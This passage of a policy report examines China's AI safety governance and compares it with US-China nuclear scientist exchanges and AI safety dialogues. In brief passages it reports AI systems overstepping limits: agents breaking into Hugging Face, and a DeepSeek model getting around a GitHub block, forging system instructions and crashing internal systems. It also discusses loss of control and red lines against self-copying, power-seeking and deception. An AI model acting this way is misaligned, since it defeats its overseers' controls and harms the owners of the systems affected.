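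At the April 2025 study session, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, a remark Zhang Xin quoted in the op-ed *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. Xi also spoke there of winning the advantage, so Johnson and those who believe China is cautious about AI are citing different parts of the same speech.

The second version of the framework, released in September 2025, described an AI seeking power after a sudden "leap" in intelligence. It added "preventing loss of control" as a principle and, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, kill switches as a technical measure. Yet politicians were still saying little about such risks. Concordia AI found that experts did most of the talking about them at an official internet conference that autumn.

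That changed in 2026. AI safety entered the national Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines stating that developers of AI agents must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reported that a third version of the framework followed on 14 September.

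An idea that began with a few scientists thus went from a Party resolution to rules for a particular kind of product in about two years. This sequence is reasonable evidence that experts supplied the concepts and much of the wording. But officials adopted frameworks, standards and guidelines for managing AI as it advances, and none of these documents is known to give anyone the power to stop a training run.

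### The people who write the standards

China's nearest equivalent to the British AI Security Institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading institutions launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as the result of years of positioning by "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials take it up. The association is a network of people who work for Tsinghua, CAICT and similar bodies. It has no budget or staff of its own, so it is hardly comparable to the British institute as a testing organization. It is more useful for helping scattered experts speak jointly, especially to foreigners.

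According to ChinaTalk, the most important safety body is a working group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and publishes the safety frameworks. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the working group. His deputies come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a centre that tests information security. Concordia AI reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting on 31 March.

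By May, more than 350 people from over 200 organizations were attending the AI safety standards meeting, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260 made AI agents one of its six AI safety priorities for the year. A report on agents proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the report dealt with everyday failures such as data leaks, but it also covered limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Standards are mostly voluntary, but a technical expert can write a precise rule into one without first persuading the Politburo.

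Concordia AI, a social enterprise that describes itself as independent, works alongside these state bodies. It helps write risk frameworks, runs a platform that monitors dangerous abilities in AI models, and publishes a newsletter that gives foreigners much of what they know about Chinese AI safety. Concordia has an interest in showing that China takes the subject seriously, but its reports are more careful than that interest might suggest, as its assessments of the Cybersecurity Law and the internet conference show.

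Few other organizations can do similar work, because independent safety research in China has almost no funding. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and says China has no equivalent partly because of its laws. Charities must work under the Party's leadership, and most donations go to approved causes such as schools and hospitals. Foreign non-profits must register with the authorities or find an approved Chinese partner. Young researchers therefore have few places to study AI risks that the state doesn't yet consider important.

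### Yellow lines and red lines

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a template for developers. Its main idea appeared the previous December in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed that AI's safety should rise at the same rate as its capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and a "yellow line" warns that a model is approaching one. The paper presented yellow lines as an extension of the policies that Anthropic and other Western companies had written for themselves.

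A developer using the framework tests its model in each area of danger and places it in a green, yellow or red zone. Below the yellow line, ordinary testing is enough. As a model approaches the line, the developer should add protective measures and oversight before continuing. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The developer would measure how close a model is to that line with two existing tests, WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge useful for biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research skills.

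The Shanghai laboratory applied the method to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It examined seven risks and found no model over a red line. No model had reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Developers may soon ignore a warning that applies to most of the industry at once. The results were also soon out of date. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), the organization reported in August 2026 that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had passed an important threshold.

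The framework resembles the checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's design but has no independent board. A developer chooses whether to adopt it and judges for itself whether its model has crossed a line. The best sign that companies are listening came in November 2026, when three people from Z.ai and five from Concordia AI wrote a version for open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). These models need the earliest checks because a company can't recall the weights after publishing them. In a national project, the state could make the two lines binding by ordering its staff to follow them.

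### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI governance online under the name Qing Yuan (2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

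Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who also collected reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The author also didn't call for anyone to slow down.

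The rest of the essay supports a cautious reading of the sentence, which comes at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. Much of what follows is about poor countries' lack of computing power, slow international negotiations and unnamed countries that impose export controls. The author wants firm safety limits, early-warning systems and AI that stays under human control, but thinks international cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That starting point suggests the author doesn't think a threat to human survival is close.

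Still, the sentence was probably deliberate. On 27 November Qiushi's website published a shorter version (*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*) that kept it. The site had also published a commentary on loss of control in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan (2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*) cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control altogether, but used the incident mainly to criticize America's market-led approach. By November the journal was presenting loss of control as a danger to every country.

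Zeng's article in Study Times had appeared less than seven weeks earlier, but nobody has shown that it influenced the essay. Both authors warned of catastrophe, but only Zeng said that developers should hold back until they could guarantee control. The comparison suggests how far the official position has moved, since the Party's main journal printed the scientists' fear but not their most demanding remedy.

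### What officials mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials often use it for political security. In September 2026 two researchers at the Central Party School published an article on the national security risks of AI. They mentioned algorithms nobody can explain and weapons that make fatal mistakes, but Colville found that much of the article was about American chips, "colour revolutions" and training data that might contradict the Party's version of history. Thorbecke writes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that in the same month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, put deepfakes and influence campaigns first among his concerns and didn't mention human extinction. The phrase "lack of control" can also mislead. When an official at the internet regulator listed it among AI's five challenges, she meant that existing defences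 can't stop AI cyberattacks.

Chinese companies must test models before release, and Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the overwhelming majority of testing time goes to political and social content. He also thinks this system would let Beijing respond to AI hacking about as smoothly as any country could. Officials already know how to demand test results and hold back a model, as they did for months in 2023. An adviser who wanted tests for deception would be asking them to extend a familiar procedure, which is easier than asking Washington to create one.

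A second doubt is that the public statements are mostly for show. China gains diplomatically by sounding more responsible than the United States, and it has rejected suggestions that would require it to give something up. When Anthropic's chief executive called for the leading companies to pace their work, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". But diplomacy doesn't explain why Zeng could address Party officials in their own newspaper, or why a police institute helps to lead a technical standards group. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues more convincingly, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that Beijing takes the risks seriously but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem.

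The third doubt is harder to answer because outsiders see little. Chinese companies have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many have no policy for whistleblowers. Some do publish embarrassing results. For example, DeepSeek disclosed that one of its models had got around a block on GitHub, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. But Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws its model had found, and now says future findings will go through state databases. Schaefer expects that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with Covid-19.

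A secret national project would leave advisers even fewer ways to raise concerns. Zhou or Zeng might still be able to warn its leaders, since both hold state posts and know the official channels. But if the leaders ignored the warning, neither could safely go to the press the way Peurifoy did when the Pentagon was slow to fix its bombs.

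## Foreign scientists in talks with Chinese experts, on nuclear weapons and on AI

Chinese safety experts can write to their own leaders, but a foreign scientist who worries about a secret Chinese project has no post in it, no clearance and no right to be heard. The same is true of a Chinese scientist who worries about an American project. Scientists in this position usually try to influence the other country's project through a track two dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially and pass what they learn to their governments. American and Chinese nuclear scientists have met like this since the 1980s, and AI scientists since 2023.

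### The academy's talks and the laboratory exchanges

The US National Academy of Sciences' committee on international security and arms control has long met its counterpart, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, to discuss arms control and security policy in general terms. In 2008 the two groups published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear terms. It was modest but useful, because some words are ambiguous, such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

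The exchanges between weapons laboratories brought scientists into much closer contact with the other country's weapons programme. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in many of them. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) gives much of the credit for them to Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist with little-known ties to the Chinese weapons programme. In 1988 Yang brought five of its scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In 1990 an American group toured the Lop Nur test site. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

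By then the exchanges had official approval. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates their start to July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Energy Department to set them up. Hecker replies that scientists had already made the exchanges possible, through more than a decade of visits and a proposal from Los Alamos, and that officials then authorized them.

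Hecker wanted the programme to cover weapon safety. His group had concluded that China relied on careful handling more than on safe design. Chinese warheads apparently lacked both insensitive explosive and "one-point safety", a design property that prevents significant nuclear yield if the explosive detonates by accident at any single point. The Chinese hosts were interested in working on both safety and security.

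But the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and the laboratories had to coordinate every contact with a group from six agencies and White House offices. The two sides worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, verifying treaties, monitoring and export controls. In June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Hecker hoped that successes like this would build enough trust to return to the subject of weapons.

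### How the Cox Report ended the laboratory programme

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its investigation to include espionage at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, the submarine warhead whose explosive had worried Drell's panel in 1990. On 25 May 1999 the committee reported publicly that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

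The committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper controls. Marco Di Capua of the Livermore laboratory disputed this in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, writing that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. He was defending his own laboratory, but Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues also found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that Chinese spies had obtained real secrets, which had probably helped China's designers concentrate on promising approaches. The panel thought the designers had more likely drawn on American designs than copied them, and it urged the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contact before ending it.

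The government didn't take that advice. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and Beijing cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. But the academy's talks continued, and people from the Chinese weapons programme kept attending. The talks probably survived because they had never involved visits to weapons laboratories, so neither government had much to defend.

In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker he wanted to resume the exchanges. The general in charge of the programme insisted on a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, got Bush administration officials to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial". The Obama administration didn't put both words in writing either. Work resumed with China's civilian institutes,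 but the weapons scientists mostly stayed away.

### Ideas that travel and skills that don't

The United States has shared some nuclear safety knowledge with rivals and withheld the rest. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the complexity of the technology helps explain these choices, along with the more obvious reason of political mistrust.

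A simple safety measure can be passed on as a general idea. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration could tell the Soviet Union that it was putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons, and Soviet engineers could design their own without learning how an American warhead was wired. Later locks were more complicated and built more deeply into the weapon, so an American engineer helping a rival install one would have to discuss the rival's design and might reveal a good deal about American ones. Much of the skill is also tacit, so a manual wouldn't be enough and the two sides would have to work together for some time. This close contact puts secrets at risk, but it is also how scientists build the trust they need to share complex technology safely.

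In 1982, Chinese specialists at Lop Nur asked Harold Agnew for help with nuclear weapon locks. Agnew, who was visiting as a private citizen, had promoted the American lock two decades earlier. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Their reading was debatable, because the treaty's ban on assistance applies to states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first in 1964. Agnew called the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker's group thought Russia might have given China the help.

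The Chinese case fits Ding's mechanism but can't prove it. Officials feared that technical help would expose secrets, as he would predict, but they also distrusted China because of espionage and its dealings with Pakistan. Protecting civilian nuclear material illustrates the mechanism better. Americans could show Chinese engineers how to guard and count the material without revealing warhead designs. This cooperation resumed after 1999, while the work with the weapons laboratories did not.

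Talks on nuclear security also produced the clearest example of foreigners changing Chinese practice. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it wasn't a problem in China, but they changed their minds after several visits and workshops. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Chinese agencies and American laboratories improved physical security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker is judging his own efforts, but the facilities did get new security equipment. Neither he nor other Americans know how many of these security measures China's weapons sites adopted.

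### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

AI scientists have mostly exchanged the kind of knowledge that Ding considers easy to share. The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who sign a joint statement at the end. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings:

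| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Governments and scientists should act globally on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | AI development needs red lines |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" that requires urgent cooperation |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should cooperate on the risk of misaligned AI |

The signatories include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. According to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website, Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. They signed as individuals, so their recommendations are not binding.

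In Beijing, the scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In Venice, they turned to enforcement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out their proposal that developers of the most advanced AI should have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system won't violate such prohibitions. An international body would coordinate these authorities, which would also report incidents and prepare for emergencies. Countries could refuse market access to companies that didn't meet the standards.

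Scientists in these dialogues have so far proposed red lines, but have not checked whether particular models have crossed them. Checking is harder because testers might have to compare their methods and look closely at the model, while scientists can state a red line in a sentence without revealing secrets.

### Other unofficial talks and the official channel

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes track two dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers Chinese and Western experts another way to work together. Bengio chairs it, and its advisory panel includes a nominee from China alongside nominees from more than 30 countries and organizations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report doesn't endorse any policy. This makes it easier for rival governments to take part, but it also means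 that their nominees haven't agreed to any limits.

Official talks have been less regular. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed a new dialogue but didn't formalize it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

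At the White House on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November was to advance the dialogue.

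The incident channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that neither government has an obvious way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model and a runaway agent would require different experts, and a government might not want to report either.

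### Whether the scientists' ideas reached governments

Several points from the dialogues later appeared in official positions.

| IDAIS proposal | Later government position |
|---|---|
| Prohibit AI that copies itself, improves itself or seeks power | China's 2024 safety framework mentions self-copying and power-seeking. Its 2026 version adds self-improvement. |
| Prohibit AI that deceives its creators | The 2026 framework mentions models that deceive evaluators. |
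| Require developers to demonstrate safety | The 2026 framework asks developers to validate safety during training. |
| Report incidents and prepare for emergencies | China added AI safety to its national emergency plan in early 2025. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. |

The resemblance is close, and the timing is consistent with the Beijing meeting having had an influence. The first Chinese framework came out six months after the meeting and well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the accident can't explain it. Yao and other Chinese participants also had standing in China, which gave them a chance to pass the ideas on.

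However, no official is known to have credited the dialogues, and other explanations are plausible. Western companies' safety policies already covered several of the same dangers, and the Chinese experts who drafted the framework could have read them. Chinese scientists may also have influenced the dialogues, bringing ideas they were already pressing on their government. By 2026 officials had many more sources. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Brookings discussion whose participants credited the International AI Safety Report and a new UN scientific panel with part of the growing agreement about risks.

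The Chinese framework is also weaker than what the scientists proposed, because they asked for prohibitions and it only offers guidance. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to watch a model being trained. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms under separate binding rules, but these apply to services offered to the public, so they might not cover a secret state project. The dialogues probably helped spread a vocabulary for describing loss of control, but there is no good evidence that they caused either government to restrict a training run.

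### Could foreign support discredit Chinese researchers?

A Chinese official who hears the same warning from a Beijing professor and an American chief executive might suspect, with some reason, that the professor is serving American interests. In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Chinese companies trying to catch up have reason to see such a slowdown as a trap.

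The nuclear scientists had a related problem after the Cox Report, when many Chinese people believed that their country's weapons pioneers owed their success to stolen American designs. Hu told Hecker that the report had damaged him personally, and some of the pioneers were hurt that even family and friends believed the claim. The government held a gala to award them medals. American accusations caused the harm, not American support, so the episode shows only that events abroad can damage a scientist's reputation at home.

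There are better reasons to think that Chinese researchers can work with foreigners without serious harm to themselves. Yao attended meetings in Beijing and Shanghai that the authorities evidently tolerated, and Zeng Yi published his warning about superintelligence in a Party newspaper after years of international work. Foreigners can also reduce the risk by starting from Chinese concerns. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers think runaway self-improvement is a long way off and worry more about political and social stability. He sees cyberattacks and runaway systems as possible common ground. A foreign expert is less likely to embarrass a Chinese colleague by helping to prevent a hacking accident than by asking for support in slowing China down.

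Such contacts can harm Americans too. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent months in solitary confinement during the spy scare, although prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers his security violations serious. Even so, other scientists of Chinese descent could reasonably have concluded that contact with China was dangerous for them.

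### Could safety cooperation strengthen a rival?

The satellite investigation that led to the Cox Report illustrates this danger. Investigators concluded that help from the company Loral had made Chinese rockets more reliable. Showing someone how to stop a rocket from failing also helps them build a more reliable missile. Loral later paid a $14 million fine, and another company, Hughes, paid $32 million.

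Contact can also make a programme stronger even if nobody reveals a secret. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapon secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, tested computer codes and did research. The Chinese weapons academy later rebuilt itself as a modern research system, partly on the American model, and China's arsenal has grown to perhaps 600 warheads. Much of what the academy learned came from published work and from scientists returning from the West, so the safety exchanges aren't mostly to blame.

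AI safety research has similar double uses. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a developer can use a good test of hacking ability to find what to improve. The risk varies widely by subject. Agreeing on what counts as an incident should give neither side a better model, and the same is mostly true of methods for checking that a data centre has stopped training. Joint work on how to elicit a model's most dangerous abilities needs far more caution, because it is closer to helping a rival with the internal design of a warhead.

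Even low-risk cooperation may be politically difficult now. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation may see any technical exchange as another way for China to copy American AI.

### Could talks produce goodwill and little else?

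While Hecker's delegation was in China in October 1994, its hosts tested a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur without telling him. Chinese scientists said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. The researcher Hui Zhang later found that the October test was used to demonstrate principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. Friendly relations between scientists had not changed the programme's purpose or made it open.

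Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of US-Chinese nuclear talks in which officials joined experts informally. Roberts found that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terms, but hadn't led to lasting policy change or greatly reduced mistrust. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*.

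Supporters of dialogue can point to what governments learn from it. Former US officials argued in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. The laboratory visits certainly provided such insight. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in 1990 worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Better knowledge of a rival can improve safety by preventing a panic like the missile gap, but it doesn't make the rival's own systems any safer. Hosts who notice that their visitors are also gathering intelligence may show them less next time.

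The Olympic security work suggests a more demanding standard for the AI dialogues, which have mostly produced statements. Participants in the Olympic work could point to improved facilities. A comparable result in AI might be a joint exercise in which both governments practised reporting a runaway agent, or a shared test that laboratories in both countries had adopted.

### Who is allowed to talk

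American participants cannot legally disclose classified information, and sharing unpublished technical information with a foreigner, even in conversation, can count as an export under export law. Published research is generally exempt, which is one reason academics can discuss AI more freely than weapons engineers can discuss warheads. Laboratory employees also face political scrutiny. A recent congressional report, which Hecker thought sounded alarmingly like the Cox Report, accused the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research.

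Chinese participants are bound by their own country's secrecy laws and need permission for many contacts. Before Hecker's 1994 visit, Yang advised him to deal with the weapons academy if he came as a scientist and with the military's science commission if he came as an official, with "no mixing". The academy's director could then approve scientific visits himself. After the Cox Report, Hu said government officials would have to play a key role in any future cooperation. After 2013, China severely restricted its nuclear experts' foreign travel, so Stanford held its workshops in Beijing. The two sides worked there on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*).

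Unofficial talks can outlast official ones. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, held a track two dialogue with Chinese organizations near Beijing in July, although rivalry had derailed the two governments' own cooperation on the subject (NTI, 2026). A national AI project would probably restrict its staff more than either country now restricts its AI researchers, and the people training the model might be unable to attend a dialogue at all. Foreign experts would then depend on someone like Yang or Hu, who was senior enough to meet them and had enough access to take their ideas into the project.
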